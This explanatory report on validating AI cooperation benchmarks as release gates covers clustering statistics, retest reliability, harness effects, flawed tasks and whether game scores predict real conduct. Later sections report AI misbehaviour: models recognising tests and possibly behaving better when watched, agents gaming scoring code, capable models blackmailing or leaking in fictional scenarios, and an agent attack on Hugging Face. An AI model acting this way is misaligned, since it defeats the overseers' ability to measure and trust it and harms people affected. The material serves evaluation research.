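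The loss of information depends on *m*, the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho), the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, one run doesn't help to predict another. If ρ is 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way. Evaluators can find the number of independent runs that their test is worth by dividing the total by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten scenarios, 30 runs of each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 31 independent ones. The table shows what happens if the evaluators allocate their runs differently.

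| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Worth this many independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 31 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 32 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 62 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 136 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Doubling the runs of the same ten scenarios adds almost no information. However many times the evaluators repeat them, the runs can't provide more information than about 33 independent runs (10/0.3).

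A ρ of 0.3 is not an extreme assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which a model's success rate varies evenly from 0% on the hardest questions to 100% on the easiest, which implies a ρ of one third. In this example, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many times the model answers each question.

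Miller also measured clustering on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. That corresponds to a design effect of about 9, close to the one in the example. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction was only 10%, so evaluators should estimate ρ from a pilot instead of using a figure from another benchmark.

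Good scenarios take time to write and check, so 300 of them may be unrealistic. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of runs per scenario:

*m* = √[(cost of a scenario / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a scenario costs $300 to write and check, a run costs $30, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.3, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is about five. Ten scenarios with 30 runs each would cost $12,000 and give as much information as 31 independent runs. Twenty-six scenarios with five runs each would cost $11,700 and give as much information as 59 independent runs.

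This works only if the new scenarios are sound and really new. Changing the suppliers' names in one template adds more scenarios to the same cluster. Poor checking can also let unsound scenarios through, as Chan and colleagues found when their contractors accepted many faulty prisoner's dilemmas.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If all 300 runs in the first row passed, the formula for independent runs would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%. With 31 effective runs, the limit is about 9%. That figure depends on a guess about how failures cluster, because a test without failures can't show it. The most cautious approach is to count each scenario once, which gives ten clean observations and a limit of 26%.

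### Error bars for a fixed test or for new situations

More runs would help a company that only wants to know how the model does in those ten scenarios. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release gate nearly always needs to measure generalized accuracy, because customers will use the model outside the evaluators' scenarios.

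*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. One option is a mixed model, which estimates how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when the same AI model answers one question repeatedly. NIST gives the example of two groups of tasks on which a set of AI models averaged about 83%. In one group, results were fairly steady on each question but differed a lot between questions, while in the other the reverse was true.

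The same distinction would help a company decide what to do about a bad cooperation score. If a purchasing model breaks agreements only in scenarios with a late delivery, developers can investigate what goes wrong there. If it breaks one agreement in six at random in every scenario, neither developers nor customers will have a similar clue to the cause.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published a related method called HiBayES. It groups runs by scenario and scenarios into broader categories, then estimates all the levels together. The estimate for a scenario with only five runs also uses results from similar scenarios, so one unlucky failure doesn't by itself lead to an estimated failure rate of 20%. But no method can make up for a test with very few scenarios. GovSim has only three, too few to estimate how much results vary between them.

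When a company compares a new model with its predecessor, it should use the same scenarios for both and analyse the difference in each scenario. By Miller's formulas, this halves the variance of the difference, compared with using separate sets of scenarios, if the two models' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios.

The most recent official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance recommends running several trials per item, estimating the required sample size, and reporting results with standard errors or confidence intervals. However, its scope excludes tests of agents and tests of propensity, and most cooperation benchmarks are both. It says its practices also apply to many agent tests,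 but agents raise further problems, including harness design.

### Retest the same model

The direct way to check reliability is to run the whole test again. The table shows how often two tests of an unchanged model, each with 100 independent episodes, would reach the same verdict under the earlier rule that a purchasing model must keep at least 80% of its agreements.

| Share of agreements the model really keeps | Chance of passing one test | Chance that two tests give the same verdict |
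|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 97% |
| 75% | 15% | 75% |
| 80% | 56% | 51% |
| 85% | 93% | 88% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

A test can therefore be very reliable for models well above or below the pass mark but no better than a coin toss for a model right at it. Running more episodes narrows the range of models that get unstable verdicts but doesn't eliminate it. Evaluators should publish a table like this for their own test, calculated from the effective number of runs.

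Nobody appears to have published a proper test-retest study of language models in economic games, with the same version of each model playing the same games on separate occasions. The closest evidence comes from *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, which found that two settings of its repeated games made little difference, as another team had found for the prisoner's dilemma. This usefully replicates a pattern, but it doesn't show that any model's score is stable.

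*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) retested models with personality questionnaires. People's scores on two occasions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. For four models that are now old, including GPT-4o, the study measured how widely scores spread over 100 runs. It concluded that people were more stable, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, because the correlations mostly reflect whether people keep their order relative to one another, while the spread reflects how much one model's answers vary. Answering a questionnaire is also very different from playing a game with a partner who reacts.

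Tests of agents on practical tasks give more reason for concern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. All the models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

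Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or none scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. With so few runs, the score is slightly too high on average. An agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2, because five tosses sometimes land the same way.

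#### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Temperature controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely next word. Rabanser and colleagues used zero wherever they could and still found inconsistent results. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change how the computer rounds numbers. This can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In a game with several agents, one changed word in an opening offer can lead to a different reply and a different deal.

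Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour under test. Miller gives an example in which merely setting the temperature to zero raises a model's average score from 67% to 75%. Similarly, an agent that cooperates 60% of the time at its normal temperature may cooperate every time at zero. Evaluators would then never see it fail to cooperate, though customers would see this in 40% of cases. A gate should use the product's settings and deal with the variation by running more episodes.

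*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends retesting at temperature zero and warns about caching. If a provider stores and reuses earlier results, repeated runs may look more stable than they are. Evaluators should confirm with the provider that every repeat is a fresh run.

### Why another team may get a different result

A second team faces all this random variation and other obstacles. The most basic is that it may not be testing the same model. Providers can update a hosted model without changing its name, and they eventually retire it. The International Network warns that the same model's capabilities may also differ between providers, for example because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It advises evaluators to check their early results against published scores.

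New versions of a model can behave very differently. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and its successor GPT-5 Mini only 6%. Cooperation rose between Google's models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. These four models faced the same range of opponents, so the comparisons are reasonably fair. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, but it played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, so its score isn't comparable with theirs. A verdict should therefore expire when the model changes, even if the change is only an upgrade.

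Commercial models used as partners may also change or disappear. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using fixed bots, like Melting Pot's, or models whose weights they can download and store. Neither will behave quite like the newest commercial agents, so a company may want to test with commercial partners too, but base the repeatable part of its verdict on the partners it can keep.

Missing details and broken code are more ordinary obstacles to repeating a result, as the replications of GovSim and the six-party negotiation benchmark showed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said in 2026 that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

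UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on the same cybersecurity tasks. They agreed on a common baseline, with ten attempts per task, and then varied the settings. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults probably made the models look less capable than they were.

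In another part of the exercise, two language models judged whether agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. If a cooperation benchmark uses a model to detect lies or threats, as PieArena does for lies, a second team with a different judge could reach a different verdict on identical transcripts, and a lenient judge could pass agents that should fail.

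Before a second team repeats the test, both teams should agree on how close their results must be. If a model's true rate of keeping agreements is 85% and each team runs 100 independent episodes, their scores will differ by about ten points or more in roughly one of 20 comparisons by chance alone. A five-point gap would therefore be unremarkable, unless one score passed and the other failed.

### The harness can change the verdict

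GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve, depended heavily on the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the context, the text that the model can take into account at once.

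With a pass mark of 80%, Astra would have failed with one harness and passed with the other. Both results might be repeatable, so running more episodes wouldn't show which one to use. The foundation treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between models, but a customer whose product includes OpenAI's context features might reasonably care more about the other result.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure cooperation, so we can't assume a negotiation test would show the same 37-point gap. But memory is at least as important when agents interact. An agent whose harness drops an early message may break a promise because it no longer has a record of it, and the scorer would count this as a betrayal.

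PieArena provides more direct evidence that a verdict can depend on the harness. When Zhu and colleagues added a harness for tracking preferences and planning, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th to 7th of 13 models in negotiations over several issues. Without the harness, several models in self-play created significantly less value than pairs of business students, but none did with it. Anyone reporting that a model "negotiates worse than people" would therefore need to say which harness it used.

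As with wording, the right test depends on what the company sells. A finished agent should be tested with the harness it will ship with. For a model that customers build on, the company should use at least one simple harness that stays the same from year to year, plus a few that resemble its customers' software. It should report each harness's result separately, because an average of 62.7% and 99.9% would be far from both scores.

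### A faulty task gives the same wrong answer every time

Repeating a test doesn't reveal mistakes in its scoring. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, about 28% of the set. At least 59% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

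OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, rated it "Flawed" in September. Since OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, the rest of the set probably has fewer faults of this kind. It could still have faults that an audit of failures alone would miss, such as tests that accept bad solutions.

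The customer-service tasks in τ-bench had a similar problem. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was considerably higher on the clean tasks, but the models weren't reliably more consistent. Consistency scores are therefore little help in finding bad tasks.

Cooperation benchmarks need the same kind of audit, which may be harder because the right action is often debatable. The people who reconstruct the payoffs for the rewording check should also confirm that the code uses the same payoffs. Reviewers should then read a random sample of passes as well as the failures, since an agent might pass by agreeing to a harmful plan or fail because its partner sent an unreadable offer. If reviewers find a fault, they should correct the scenario for every model and recalculate the old scores, rather than excuse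 only the model awaiting launch.

### Open materials and secret scenarios

Open materials make these errors easier to find. Researchers who replicated GovSim and the six-party benchmark could repair the code only because it was public. Rabanser and colleagues corrected their consistency formula after readers of an early version of the paper found a mistake in it.

But public scenarios can end up in training data, either through routine collection or because developers train on them deliberately. A model might then learn to share the fish in a particular lake without becoming more cooperative elsewhere. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

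Zhu and colleagues are sceptical of hidden tests, which they say reduce transparency and can still leak. They argue that a negotiation between two models is harder to game because it has no fixed answer key. This is a fair point about bargaining strength, since a memorised opening offer may not work on a new opponent. The argument is weaker for propensities, such as a tendency to make threats. A developer who knows the scenarios could train a model never to make threats in them, against any opponent, without changing how it behaves in other negotiations.

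Testing a hosted model also exposes a secret test's scenarios, because evaluators have to send them to the provider's computers. Evaluators should get a written commitment that the provider won't keep the prompts or train on them. Inside a company, the staff who train the model shouldn't have access to the gate's scenarios or individual transcripts before the decision.

Several arrangements preserve most of the benefits of both approaches:

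- **Publish the method and keep the final scenarios secret.** The evaluators release the rules, harness, scoring code and a set of practice scenarios. Other teams can check how the test works and build their own versions.
- **Compare open and secret scores.** If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that keeps 96% of its agreements in the open scenarios and 81% in the secret ones may have trained on the open set.
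- **Let an outside body hold the secret set.** A second team can then repeat the test on the body's computers without taking the scenarios away.
- **Retire scenarios and publish them.** After each major release, the evaluators disclose some of the scenarios they used and replace them. They keep a few in common between editions so that scores remain comparable.
- **Publish a digital fingerprint of the secret files before testing.** When the files eventually become public, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody altered them after seeing the results.

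NIST has started to offer something like the third arrangement. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme tests models on data that their developers can't see, in what NIST (2026) calls a sequestered environment. Taking part is voluntary. NIST says the first three tasks concern image analysis, so a cooperation benchmark would need new software and probably a new source of funding.

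For a release gate, the best choice is probably an open method with secret final scenarios held by someone outside the model's development team. Keeping the whole suite secret would leave outsiders with no way to find mistakes like those in SWE-bench. A fully open suite is fine for research.

### What to freeze and archive

Evaluators should fix the following items before the first counted episode. Most come from the International Network's guidance, but the partners, turn order and payoffs are additions for multi-agent tests.

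| Item | What to fix and record |
|---|---|
| Model under test | Exact version, provider, date of access and any known details of how the provider serves it |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, limits on length and cost, and which safeguards are on |
| Partners | Exact model versions or bot code, with their prompts and settings |
| Harness | A numbered copy of the code, all prompts, memory rules, tools and the turn order |
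| Scenarios | Full text, payoffs, number of rounds, source of each scenario and groups of related ones |
| Randomness | The seeds, or starting values, for everything the evaluators can control |
| Scoring | Code for reading replies, treatment of unreadable ones, and the judge model with its instructions |
| Plan | Number of scenarios and runs, pass mark, allowed exclusions and method of analysis |

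Afterwards, evaluators should archive every transcript, including the judge's, and label each run as practice or final. The International Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on a separate set of items and to leave the final set alone until they have finished. Otherwise, they may tune the harness until it works unusually well on the scenarios that decide the verdict.

If a partner model has to change, the evaluators should test the same model with both the old and new partners while both are still available. The difference in scores estimates how much the new partner will shift results. They can also replay a small fixed set of episodes at intervals to detect silent updates. They would need about 140 independent episodes before the change and 140 after it to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the share of agreements kept from 95% to 85%.

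## Check whether behaviour in the game predicts conduct in use

A release gate also needs threat-model validity, meaning that the score has to predict how a model's agents behave after release. Evaluators can get the same verdict under every wording and on every repeat even if the score doesn't predict that behaviour.

Very few researchers have checked whether behaviour in the game predicts conduct in use. No published study appears to compare frontier models' scores on a cooperation benchmark with harm their agents later caused to customers, suppliers or anyone else.

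### The closest evidence

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, came closest to testing this. They had 41 open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters play six games from behavioural economics. In one, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. Everybody earns 10 if all choose 10, but if one player switches to 0, the other nine lose 10 each, so a high effort makes sense only for a player who trusts all the others.

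The same models then worked as research teams. In each run, four teams of two or three agents took turns analysing a dataset and writing a report on a shared budget. The datasets were synthetic, so Kumar and colleagues knew the right answers. Models that chose higher efforts in the game wrote more accurate reports. The link held after Kumar and colleagues controlled for several other factors, and they concluded that general ability doesn't fully explain it. The games were typically 67 times faster to run than the research tasks.

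This is evidence that a simple game can predict behaviour in a richer setting. But the research agents all had the same goal, so the study can't show how a model treats partners whose interests conflict with its own. A model that shares a budget well with colleagues might still threaten a supplier. The study's outcome was also the quality of a report, which is not a direct measure of conduct.

Economists have had trouble establishing whether people's behaviour in games predicts their conduct elsewhere. In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) compared people's behaviour in several games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. The games explained both poorly. In a review of earlier studies, they found that only 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant. The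 average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. Language models may be more consistent than people, but this would need to be demonstrated.

Cooperation may not even carry over from one round to the next. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that placed cooperative agents among the players and then tested the models for transfer in a single final round. The cooperation these agents encouraged mostly depended on the setting. The identity of the model predicted behaviour in the final round better than what the model had just experienced.

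Average behaviour in a game can also match average behaviour in use even when the individual decisions differ. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of language-model agents could reproduce the overall course of cooperation in a human experiment without reproducing how individuals behaved. Suppose a purchasing model keeps 90% of its agreements both in a game and in a trial with real suppliers. The game predicted the average, but the model might break agreements at random in the game, while in the trial it breaks them only with small suppliers who can't afford to sue. Evaluators should compare when failures happen and whom they affect, as well as how many there are.

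### GT-HarmBench adds realistic stories to simple games

GT-HarmBench casts AI risks as two-player games in an attempt to bring such games closer to real dangers. In its first version (February 2026), 15 models played against copies of themselves and reached the best joint outcome in 62% of 2,009 stories and 44% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues have since cut the set to 1,535 stories, and the figures are now 61% and 47%. Two players choosing at random would both cooperate 25% of the time.

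GPT-5 Mini's rate of mutual cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas rose from 29% in the first version to 66% in the current one, while the averages barely changed and 12 of the other 14 models moved by two points or less. Such a large change in one model may come from how the researchers ran it or read its answers. Anyone who relied on the first figure would have badly misjudged the model.

The stories strongly affect how models behave. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numerical payoffs to them, models chose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, with options called A and B, the rate of mutual cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas fell from 98% to zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2% to zero for Grok 4.1 Fast. Removing the stories therefore eliminated a 96-point gap between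 the two models. The two tests can't both be good predictors of what the models would do as purchasing agents, and nobody has found out which is better.

Cobben and colleagues also tested five institutions, such as contracts and side payments, by adding a few sentences to each story. A trusted mediator helped most, raising the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 points. But the mediator's message recommended the action that was best for the group, so the models may just have followed that advice. GovSim's universalization prompt had a similar flaw.

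Messages and contracts backfired in chicken, raising the collision rate from 6% to 26% and 38% respectively. They assured each player that the other would give way, and many models responded by refusing to give way themselves. Because both copies had received the same assurance, they collided. A company can't assume that a safeguard that helps in one game will help in another.

### A story about catastrophe is still a story

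In one GT-HarmBench scenario, a defence minister has to choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment. This doesn't necessarily mean that Grok would be more likely to start an arms race.

The test can't support that conclusion. The model controls no weapons, faces no rival and only picks one of two options. A real minister could delay, demand inspections or consult an ally. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their models give advice instead of acting, and that one-off games leave out reputation and private information. GPT-5.1 rated the severity of each story and gave 60% of them at least 7 out of 10, but nobody checked those ratings against an independent standard. A high severity rating is also no evidence that the model's choice would carry over to a real crisis.

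A model's actions can differ from the advice it gives. *PropensityBench* found a stark gap between what models professed to know about safety policies and what they did. It also found that models with a low tendency to misbehave became much riskier under pressure to complete a task. Asking a model about arms control applies no such pressure. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that answers from a model without tools or memory are poor evidence of how an agent with them will behave, and that evaluators need realistic environments with genuine opportunities to cause harm.

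The stories have some value, since no evaluator can stage a real catastrophe. They are reasonable evidence for a narrower claim, such as what the model will recommend to an official who asks it for a quick decision. For an agent that acts, it is better to build a sandbox, a sealed copy of its working environment, and see whether the agent actually carries out a smaller harm of the same kind, such as sabotaging a simulated competitor.

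### Some models are too weak to defect

A cooperative choice is evidence of restraint only if the model can identify what it would gain by acting selfishly. We can check this in GT-HarmBench because Cobben and colleagues also asked models to identify each game and its equilibrium, an outcome where neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection.

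| Model | Identifies the game | Finds the equilibrium | Both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, with story | Both cooperate, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 87% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 87% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 53% | 79% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 47% | 84% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 16% | 77% | 0% |

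Llama 3.2 3B showed little understanding of the games, yet it cooperated more than GPT-5.2. A company that looked only at the cooperation score would prefer Llama, which was probably just reacting to the tone of the story.

Its results with bare payoffs are no more meaningful, because it was probably picking the same letter regardless of the payoffs. That would explain why it defected every time in the prisoner's dilemma, without assuming it was ruthless. It also failed every time in a game where one option is best for both players whatever happens, though it had got that game right every time when it was presented with a story.

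Across the 12 models with both scores, the correlation between finding the equilibrium and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma stories is −0.42. Better strategists may cooperate less, but chance could easily explain a correlation this size in so few models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clear exception. It understood the games well and cooperated anyway, so its cooperation score is much better evidence of restraint than Llama's.

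To check for strategic weakness, evaluators can tell the model to earn as many points as possible for itself and pair it with a bot that always cooperates. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a competent selfish player would earn 50 points. If the model earns 30, it has cooperated throughout, and evaluators should read its reasoning to find out whether it refused to exploit the bot or failed to notice that it could. If it failed to notice, its ordinary cooperation score shouldn't count in its favour. Evaluators should repeat this check on every new model, because a later model may notice that it can exploit the bot.

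### Some models recognise the test

A good score can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often recognise evaluations. Kovarik and colleagues argued that year that testers should allow for sophisticated strategic behaviour by AI systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since shown signs of recognising tests.

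Cooperation benchmarks may be especially easy to recognise as tests. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most famous examples in social science, and few real negotiations include a payoff table.

Cobben and colleagues had another model check 2,666 records of the tested models' reasoning for evaluation awareness, and it flagged nine (0.34%). This is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning for five of the ten models. The models also date from 2025, before the Astra results.

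A stronger check is to compare the model's behaviour in two versions of the same negotiation. Evaluators could present one as an obvious game and set the other in an ordinary day's work, with old emails, unpaid invoices and a tool that sometimes fails. If the model keeps 97% of its agreements in the obvious game and 84% in the disguised one, the company should use the 84% figure.

Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators can check this by mixing disguised episodes with records of genuine use and asking the model to sort them. If it does clearly better than chance, the disguise isn't good enough. The model may still have behaved as it would in genuine use, but the equal scores are no longer good evidence that it did.

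### The score may only measure general ability

More capable models tend to do better at some cooperation games. For example, scores on reasoning quizzes predicted most of the GovSim results. If capability also affects conduct in use, a game score could appear to predict conduct while adding no information beyond an ordinary capability test.

Ren and colleagues raised this concern about safety benchmarks in a 2024 paper called *Safetywashing*. The standard check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures are related once ability has been taken into account:

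partial correlation = (*r*gc − *r*ga × *r*ca) / √[(1 − *r*ga²)(1 − *r*ca²)]

Here *r*gc is the correlation between the game score and conduct, *r*ga between the game score and ability, and *r*ca between conduct and ability. Suppose the game score has a correlation of 0.5 with good conduct. If both have a correlation of 0.7 with ability, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02, so the game score adds almost no information about conduct beyond what ability already provides. If both correlations with ability were only 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.45, and the game would be worth running.

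Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied a similar check to agent-safety benchmarks. None of these benchmarks measures cooperation, but the lessons apply to ones that do. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured ability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ability correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated customer service. After adjusting for ability, they could not detect any remaining relationship between success and the three safety scores that had enough data to analyse. However, the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

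Whether ability correlated with better or worse behaviour also depended on the outcome measured. In fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44. A cooperation score that mostly tracked ability might therefore predict both good customer service and more blackmail.

One safety score did better. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had an adjusted correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks, though the interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation is probably strong because both tests concern compliance with harmful requests. A narrow test seems more likely to predict the same behaviour in a different format than good conduct in general.

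#### Too few models can produce a convincing mistake

Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks disappeared with more models. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

A company that compares game scores with conduct will probably have the same problem. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8. Several models from one developer also provide less evidence than the same number from different developers, because they share training methods.

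It also helps to test a baseline that gives the same response every time. On R-Judge, a benchmark of spotting unsafe behaviour, always answering "unsafe" earned a better headline score than five of the 21 models. Similarly, an agent that always cooperates would get a perfect score in GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, although any dishonest partner could exploit it. The gate needs another test if this agent can pass it.

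### Try the test on models with known faults

Evaluators can train models to show a particular fault instead of waiting for enough models to misbehave in public. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* recommends using such models, known as model organisms, to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

For a purchasing model, researchers could train one copy to break agreements whenever a cheaper supplier appears, and another to threaten sellers who refuse a discount. They could also train a few copies in a similar way on harmless, unrelated habits, so that signs of extra training alone wouldn't identify the harmful copies. Evaluators would then run the test without knowing which copy was which.

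If a faulty copy passes, the company has found a false pass before it could hurt anyone. Even if the test catches all ten faulty copies, it could still miss up to 26% of similar models, by the formula for unbroken runs given earlier. The faults must also appear in situations outside the training examples, because a copy that misbehaves only in one scripted scene is too easy to catch.

The main weakness of this method is that deliberately trained faults may be cruder than natural ones. A model that learned to make threats as a side effect of competitive training might make them rarely, and only when it expected not to be caught. Passing this check is necessary for a gate, but it doesn't prove that the test will work on a real launch candidate.

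### Measure separate properties instead

Some researchers think more prisoner's dilemma tests won't help much, however carefully evaluators run them. They argue that simple games differ too much from real use, while complicated games are more realistic but make it hard to distinguish cooperation from general reasoning. They propose measuring the properties that make agents cooperate or fight, and finding out separately how each property affects outcomes.

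The table gives four such properties, with examples for a purchasing agent.

| Property | Possible test | What a bad result might predict |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | Let the agent pay a small cost to hurt a stranger, with nothing else to gain. | It sabotages a competitor after losing a contract. |
| Trustworthiness | Make it more and more profitable to break a promise. | It cancels orders when a cheaper supplier appears. |
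| Coerciveness | Pair it with sellers who give in to threats. | It threatens suppliers to get discounts. |
| Exploitability | Pair it with a partner who repeatedly takes advantage of it. | It keeps paying a supplier who never delivers. |

A single property, such as trustworthiness, is easier to test thoroughly than a whole game. Evaluators can test it with a loan, a delivery date and a confidential document, and check whether the results agree. They can also rule out selfish strategy as an explanation by designing the test so that the model loses nothing by helping, as in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. The test is also harder to recognise, because a single promise is easier to hide in an ordinary task than an entire social dilemma is.

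The results are also more useful to developers. A finding like "the model breaks promises when it can save more than 10%" gives them a specific behaviour to work on, whereas a fishery collapse in month seven could have half a dozen causes.

But this approach has a serious problem of its own. If whoever writes the list leaves out an important property or defines it badly, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous. A property may also depend on the partner, as when an agent keeps its promises to people but not to other AI agents.

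### What only a whole simulation can reveal

Properties that look harmless alone can be destructive together. An agent might cooperate in 99% of rounds, defect by accident in the other 1%, and never cooperate again after a partner defects. With a forgiving partner, it would look almost perfect. But if two such agents trade for 50 rounds, the chance that neither defects by accident is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so cooperation would break down in nearly two thirds of pairings.

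In this example, evaluators could have predicted the breakdown by combining the two properties. Larger groups are much harder to predict. Separate tests of honesty, spite and trustworthiness probably wouldn't have led anyone to forecast the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A simulation with many agents, a shared channel and a task that was impossible to complete honestly might have revealed the danger.

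For a release gate, it is better to measure properties first and then use whole simulations to test predictions based on them. Suppose model A breaks 12% of its promises when doing so is profitable, and model B breaks 4%. Before running a simulated market, evaluators would write down the prediction that A will break about three times as many agreements as B in similar circumstances. If such predictions keep coming true for models that weren't used to develop the tests, the company has good reason to rely on the property scores.

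If a prediction fails, the company should trust the simulation's result and find out what the list missed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found that agents sometimes score well by finding the answers or exploiting the scoring code, and that one weakness can make an agent much less useful in practice even as its overall score rises. Reading the transcripts is the only way to catch either problem. Model A might have kept its agreements in a simulated market only because no cheaper supplier appeared.

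A company that sells one finished purchasing agent could reasonably put more weight on a whole simulation than on any list of properties, if the simulation closely matches the product, with the same harness, tools and kinds of partner. Such a company ultimately cares about outcomes and doesn't need to know which property caused them. But a company that sells a general model can't simulate every market its customers will enter, so it needs measurements that carry over from one market to another.

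Both methods still compare one artificial test with another. A gate needs evidence from agents doing real work, at first with low stakes, close monitoring and a person who can reverse their decisions. Evaluators should record their predictions before that work begins and count harms the same way they did in the test.

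## Put the validation work in order and set the pass rule

Evaluators should start with quick, inexpensive checks that could show a cooperation benchmark isn't worth piloting. A pilot with real customers is the most convincing check, but also the slowest and most expensive.

Evaluators should generally begin with the step that has the lowest cost relative to its chance of exposing a fatal fault, unless that step needs results from another. Suppose control conditions cost $2,000 and expose a fatal fault in half of all suites, while an independent replication costs $50,000 and exposes a fatal fault in a fifth of them. Running the controls first costs $27,000 on average, because half the suites never reach the replication. Running the replication first costs $51,600 on average.

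García and colleagues, for example, needed only ten runs per setup to find that an agent could pass the six-party negotiation benchmark without talking to anybody. Any money spent on a pilot before those runs would have been wasted.

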